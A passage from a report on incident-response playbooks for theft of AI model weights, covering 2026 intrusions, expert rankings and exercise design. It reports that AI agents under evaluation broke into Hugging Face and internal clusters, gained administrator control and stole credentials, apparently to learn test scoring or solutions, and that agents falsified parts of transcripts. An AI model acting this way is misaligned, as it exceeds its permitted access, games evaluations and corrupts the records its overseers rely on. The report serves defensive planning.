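The first is a list of security contacts at other developers who can be reached at any hour. After an unexplained attack by AI agents, the victim could send these contacts the addresses and account names it had seen, along with hashes of the stolen credentials. A recipient could compare the hashes with files in its own systems without either company revealing a working password. The contacts could also help after a weight theft, for instance by checking whether the thief had stored pieces of the model on their service.

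The second is a routine search of the developer's own outgoing traffic whenever another company reports an unexplained intrusion. Many AI developers use Hugging Face every day, so a connection to it proves nothing by itself, but one from a test that should have had no internet access would be much more suspicious. The search requires logs that record which job, model and account sent each request. In a weight theft, investigators could use the same records to tell whether an employee, an outside intruder or one of the developer's own agents took the file.

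These logs are useful only if agents can't change them. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI states that none of the manipulation attempts it observed affected the logs that its automated graders and monitors ultimately receive. The two findings may concern different records. Either way, responders should compare the agents' transcripts with network and storage logs that the agents cannot access.

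#### Finding every copy of the model

By 23 July, OpenAI had shut down all work that used the family of internal research models mainly responsible for the incident and had restricted access to their weights. On 29 July, it found and shut down another, little-used checkpoint from the same family. It moved the checkpoints into restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began replacing their encryption keys.

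OpenAI missed that checkpoint for six days even though it was searching its own systems as part of a company-wide response. The delay is direct evidence for keeping an automated register of copies. After a theft, an intruder could come back for a checkpoint that the search overlooked.

Outsiders can check only part of this account. METR sent two of its own researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to work at OpenAI for a total of six days. They examined the agents' behaviour, mostly between 7 and 13 July. Their review did not cover OpenAI's response or planned repairs, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. OpenAI's claim that its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach therefore rests on the company's own analysis.

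### Two cases of late notice

Two other cases from 2026 help show how long a developer can take to recognise and report unauthorised access. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests dating back to April. In a case involving OpenAI and a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, the access took place in June, OpenAI learned of it in August, and it told the Australian government on 10 September.

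| Case | When the access took place | When the developer recognised it | When it told outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face on 20 July, the public on 21 July |
| Anthropic's tests | From April | By July | Public disclosure in July |
| Medicare portal | June | August | The Australian government on 10 September |

In the Medicare case, at least a month passed before OpenAI knew about the access, and at least ten more days passed before it told the government. Better logs and alerts could shorten the first delay. The second depends on who may authorise a report and how much they insist on knowing before approving it. An incomplete first report would let the affected government begin its own investigation.

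The dates for the Anthropic case are less informative because they do not show when its staff first had evidence of a breach. The gap of about three months could reflect slow detection, a long investigation or both. Even so, the two cases give developers reason to plan for discovering a weight theft months after it happened. In both cases, the companies were tracing access connected with their own systems, and an outside thief trying to hide would probably be harder to trace.

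### What an incident without stolen weights can prove

None of the 2026 incidents was a theft of frontier weights, so a playbook can draw only limited lessons from them. The Hugging Face case does not test the five closure conditions proposed for recovery after weight theft, because the company could replace its stolen credentials and end its response.

The incidents also provide little evidence about egress alarms. The largest stolen file whose size OpenAI gives was 731 megabytes, and a two-terabyte model is more than 2,700 times larger. This case doesn't show whether a developer's staff would notice a two-terabyte transfer, or whether a limit on outgoing traffic would slow it down enough.

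The attackers were also unusual in that they were trying to pass a test and left logs that Hugging Face could recover. A state intelligence service would probably be more careful, so the reconstruction of 17,600 actions may be close to the best that responders can expect. Even with this evidence, the investigators disagreed about the motive. Hugging Face believed that the agents were trying to steal the test solutions, while METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. Responders to a weight theft should therefore judge which copies are at risk by what the intruder could reach, rather than by guessing the motive.

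The objection is much weaker for the early stages of a response, because identifying an intruder and cutting off access take similar work whatever the intruder wants. At Hugging Face, agents went from running code on one machine to administrator control across several clusters in less than 13 hours. OpenAI reports no theft of weights from its own systems, but its agents also gained administrator control of a cluster within them. The same access would have helped an intruder trying to steal checkpoints.

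Unlike in the 2026 intrusions, real weights escaped in the LLaMA and Mistral leaks, and the companies had to deal with the consequences. But neither company also had to remove an intruder or warn the public about a dangerous model. No public case has required a developer to do all three at once, so for now developers can practise the combination only in simulated exercises.

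## What exercises and expert panels found

Rehearsing for a weight theft takes time that staff could spend preventing one. The best available evidence on that trade-off is a 2026 ranking in which experts compared incident response playbooks with dozens of other ways to improve AI security. US agencies have also run exercises and a large workshop on AI incidents. Most of this work covers AI incidents in general, so it applies only partly to stolen weights.

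### How experts ranked playbooks

Gekker and colleagues first interviewed five of the 30 specialists they had invited and drew up a list of about 60 possible projects. Fourteen people then attended a workshop: seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society. They added their own ideas and rated the importance of each project from 1 to 5. Seven more experts estimated how much effort each project would take, and two researchers counted the serious efforts already under way.

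To match the scoring guide's descriptions of each rating, the researchers converted the five ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100. They then calculated:

cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The added 1 stands for the proposed project, which shares credit equally with existing efforts. The table gives the scores for six of the projects.

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
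|---|---|---|
| National strategy to deter theft and sabotage | 46.89 | 0.18 |
| Confidential computing | 42.73 | 0.02 |
| Audits of AI companies' security | 36.83 | 1.74 |
| Specifications for top-tier red-teaming (simulated attacks) | 18.00 | 1.27 |
| AI-specific incident response recommendations | 11.50 | 1.00 |
| A hub of AI security resources | 8.75 | 2.29 |

Incident response has the fourth-highest raw score for cost-effectiveness but ranks third in the published list because Gekker and colleagues left out audits, which were already among the ten most important projects. Incident response is not among those ten.

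The two results are compatible. The experts rated playbooks much less important than a deterrence strategy, but the cost-effectiveness formula also accounts for effort and work already under way. Dividing each project's importance by its cost-effectiveness gives a combined figure for those two factors, which is 11.5 for incident response and about 260 for the deterrence strategy. This figure does not show how much each factor contributes to the gap. The ranking therefore gives someone looking for a good return on limited effort a reason to write a playbook, but not to write one instead of protecting the weights. Gekker and colleagues note that numerous efforts to improve AI incident response already exist and advise reviewing them first.

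The high rank is also fragile. An average above 10 requires at least one rating of 5, because a 4 counts for only 10. If one workshop participant had given incident response a 4 instead of a 5, its average would have fallen by at least 6.4 points, and it would have ranked tenth at best in the published list. The finding that it is not among the most important projects is firmer, because one more 5 would still have left it well short of them. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that small groups make the scores sensitive to individual judgements.

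The workshop participants rated incident response for AI as a whole, which includes leaked customer data and manipulated prompts, and did not vote on a playbook for stolen weights. Specialist authors wrote the analysis of each priority afterwards. The judgement that model theft falls largely outside existing frameworks and the call for clear authority to take disruptive action are theirs, not the panel's. The panel did consider weight theft under its most important project, whose description gave sanctions in response to a theft as an example.

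Some of the authors could profit from the recommendations. Three work for Irregular, a security company formerly called Pattern Labs, and two of the three founded it and own shares. Irregular sells red-teaming and audits, both of which scored well, and its researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop. Another author co-founded a start-up that makes tools for monitoring AI agents. RAND gave the full disclosure to peer reviewers who had no financial stake in the results, and asked them whether the method favoured the authors' companies and whether the evidence supported the recommendations.

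That review is a reasonable safeguard against bias, but the 14 people were recruited largely through professional networks and are not a representative sample of the field. The conflict of interest is less worrying for playbooks than for red-teaming or audits, because playbooks are not among the recommendations that the disclosure links to Irregular's business.

Gekker and colleagues want companies to test playbooks in operational exercises before adopting them widely, and they list model theft as one scenario to simulate. Theft needs its own exercise because many of their example responses for AI providers, such as retraining a model or freezing fine-tuning, are better suited to tampering.

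### CISA's exercises of 2024

A tabletop exercise is a discussion in which participants work through a scripted incident without touching live systems. CISA ran two on AI through its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership with industry and other governments. The first, on 13 June 2024, brought together more than 50 AI experts, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *CISA, JCDC, Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise* (2024). They worked through a simulated cyber incident involving an AI-enabled system and discussed how to share information about it.

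According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the second exercise tested a draft playbook with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators that were adopting AI. CISA published the finished *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* in January 2025. It is a guide to voluntary information sharing between companies and government, so a developer would still need its own procedure for stopping a theft.

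CISA's published aims for the series fit that purpose. They cover opportunities to share information, companies' response procedures for a multi-stage AI incident, and weaknesses in government and industry plans. None mentions model weights. CISA posted the first scenario on the same page but did not include timings or scores, so other organisations could reuse the scenario but could not compare their performance with that of the original participants.

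In his blog post *Thoughts*, Lucas praised the exercise and wanted CISA to run more, but he considered "information sharing" too broad a problem to solve as a whole. He suggested asking what specific problem better information would solve for each party.

The criticism applies well to weight theft, because the parties need different information. A cloud provider needs account names and network addresses within minutes so that it can preserve logs. A public health agency instead needs an assessment of what the model could help someone make. If a playbook's only instruction is to "notify partners", staff have to work out during the incident what to send each one.

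### The stolen-weights scenario and what has changed

In 2024, Wasil and colleagues wrote scenarios and used them to look for gaps in the US government's preparations, without asking officials to play them through. This method can identify missing powers and unclear duties, but not how quickly officials would respond.

In their theft scenario, an American company has built a model that can greatly accelerate AI research. The company wants to stop for a few months to develop safeguards. It limits access to the weights, runs an insider-threat programme and occasionally hires outside testers. US intelligence agencies have signs that foreign states know about the model. One of those states steals the weights, probably with an insider's help, and uses the model to build more powerful ones.

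The scenario rests on assumptions that Wasil and colleagues consider plausible but not certain. They assume, for example, that AI progress could speed up sharply once AI systems do the research, and that methods of controlling those systems could fall behind. A theft would be much less dangerous if both assumptions were wrong, although a stolen model could still help with cyberattacks.

They found gaps at three points:

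- Detection. Developers had to report the results of formal safety tests to the government, but not a dangerous ability that a researcher noticed by chance.
- Escalation. An official who received a warning might not know whom to tell, or might tell a superior who did not understand why it mattered.
- Response. Officials had few prepared plans and would have even fewer options once someone had stolen the weights.

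For a model that escapes its developer's control, Wasil and colleagues list steps for the first 48 hours: halt its development, secure the weights and convene experts. For stolen weights, they give no such list and argue that most of the government's effort should go into prevention. Prevention does deserve most of the money, but officials would still have urgent work after a theft, such as warning the makers of vulnerable software. A similar list would help them start.

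Wasil and colleagues relied on reporting rules from a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. State laws and the EU Code of Practice have since introduced other reporting duties. Wasil and colleagues also recommended preparedness plans with written triggers, regular drills, and auditors based inside AI companies. Federal agencies took up some of these ideas in 2026, on a voluntary basis.

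On 14 May 2026, NIST held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. The participants identified gaps similar to those a weight playbook has to fill, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. They wanted detailed records of deployed models and outside suppliers, better preservation of evidence, and contracts that require vendors to report incidents. They also suggested tabletop exercises on failures of AI agents, but not on theft.

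MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to adapt SP 800-61 to AI. The agency is considering one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems and possibly another on misuse and malfunction. Weight theft would belong in the first part. Until NIST publishes that part, developers will have to keep adding their own procedures to Revision 3.

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate AI agents. The agencies recommend drills, severity scoring and independent auditors, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* notes that the agencies drew on Revision 3 and NIST's experience testing frontier models.

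The practices cover a narrower problem than weight theft. The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take. This definition would cover a model that copied its weights out of the network on its own initiative, but not an employee who stole them or an intruder who tricked an agent into sending them out.

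Several of the steps would still help after an ordinary theft. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies ask operators to pay particular attention to channels through which an agent could copy weights. Before restarting any agents, operators are also asked to check logs, egress rules and shutdown controls, and to resume only if senior leaders accept the risk. The decision-rights table proposes a stricter rule for restarts, under which the forensic lead can also block them.

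The practices partly address the escalation problem, at least for control incidents. They list offices at NIST and the NSA that will accept voluntary reports, in addition to any report a company must make to CISA. A developer should put all three agencies on its contact list and note which incidents go to each, because a theft involving an agent could concern all of them.

### What an exercise can reveal

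Tabletop exercises are good at exposing confusion between people. Two executives may discover that each thought the other could stop a training run. A security manager may find that the cloud provider's phone number reaches a sales office, or that the contract doesn't let the provider cut a link without written approval. A company can fix these problems in a week at little cost.

FedScoop's opinion article *Can government and industry prove they're ready for a cyberattack?* gives an example in which an attacker still has access after being detected. An analyst notices that someone is misusing a password but does not know who can approve disabling the account. The manager of the affected service wants to know more about the consequences first, and the notice to a federal partner lacks the evidence the partner would need to act.

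A tabletop exercise can't show whether containment would defeat a capable intruder, because the facilitator decides what happens. If a participant says she has blocked outbound traffic, the facilitator decides whether the transfer stops. In a real network, the intruder might have a second route out. Participants in an exercise are also awake, expecting trouble and usually in the same room.

A live drill also tests whether the alarm sounds, whether anyone answers at night and whether the block stops the data. Professional testers can go further and try to steal a file by any method the company permits. But they work under limits of time, law and budget that a foreign intelligence service does not share, so their failure is only weak evidence that such a service would fail too.

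Passing a few exercises proves little about a team's ability. A team that handles only half of all incidents correctly has a one in 16 chance of passing four independent exercises in a row. Frequent small drills are therefore more informative than one elaborate exercise a year. Calling the on-call commander and deputy at random times, for example, takes minutes and can be done every month.

### An exercise for a weight playbook

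The exercise proposed here has a live part, which tests speed, and a tabletop part on the next working day, which tests the decisions that would take days or weeks in a real theft.

The live part is a more detailed version of the surprise audit suggested for checking developers' promises. The organisers create a file of random data, enter it in the register as a checkpoint and start copying it to a machine the company owns outside its network. Random data is worthless to a thief, and because it does not compress, it transfers like a real encrypted file. The organisers record when the copying starts, when the first alert appears, when a person opens it, when someone declares an incident and when outbound traffic is blocked. They also record when data stops arriving at the receiving machine, which may be later if the first block missed a route.

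The amount of data that escapes is a better measure of success than time alone. Suppose the company sets the limit at 125 gigabytes, the size of a two-terabyte model after 16-fold compression. Staff who stop the transfer after 12 minutes would lose 90 gigabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second link and pass, but would lose 900 gigabytes over a ten-gigabit link and fail. If the limit were 20 gigabytes, to allow for 100-fold compression, staff would almost certainly fail even on the slower link, and more training would not help.

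| Part | Injected event | What it tests | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live | The false checkpoint starts to leave the network. | Detection and authority to cut egress | A cut within 5 minutes of a responder seeing the alert, with less than 125 GB gone |
| Live | The on-call commander does not answer. | Deputies | A declaration within 15 minutes of the first call |
| Live | A genuine but unusual transfer starts. | Judgement | If staff block it, they restore it within 15 minutes of finding the matching job |
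| Tabletop | Logs show that a participant opened the file last week. | Treatment of possible insiders | The participant hands over and loses access to the evidence at once |
| Tabletop | Records for a second checkpoint are missing. | Decisions under uncertainty | The team writes "cannot tell" and treats the checkpoint as taken |
| Tabletop | The owner of the training run asks to restart early. | The power to block a restart | Training stays paused until the forensic lead agrees |
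| Tabletop | A stranger reports a service that answers exactly like the stolen model. | Outside reports and warnings | The report reaches the commander, who has warnings ready for government and other developers within 4 hours |
| Tabletop | The chief executive wants to announce that the case is closed. | Closure | The team checks all five closure conditions and names an owner for the continuing watch |

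The exercise includes a legitimate transfer because a team could otherwise pass by blocking everything. The last two events test recovery after a theft. Participants should have to write the actual warnings and the closure record, because writing a warning that helps a public health agency without revealing how to make a weapon is much harder than agreeing in a meeting that someone would send one.

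Only a few people should know about the live part beforehand, but one of them must be on duty with the power to end it. Staff should treat every alert as real until that person confirms otherwise through a channel they can verify, because a real intruder might strike during a drill. Pausing a large training run is expensive, so nobody should actually do it. Staff can place the call and give the order, and an organiser can record the time and stop them before the run pauses.

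The company should write down the success criteria before the exercise, as the FedScoop article recommends, so that nobody can change them afterwards. Someone outside the response team should do the scoring. The whole exercise should count as failed if more data escapes than the limit allows or if the team can't reach anyone with authority, even if the next day's discussion goes well. Every other fault should get an owner and a deadline, and once the owner reports a fix, the organisers should repeat the event that exposed the fault.

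Once a team passes the scripted version, outside testers can try a method of their own choosing, such as copying the file slowly over a week. If nobody notices, the company's five-minute limit for cutting egress never applies, and the company learns that it should work on detection next.
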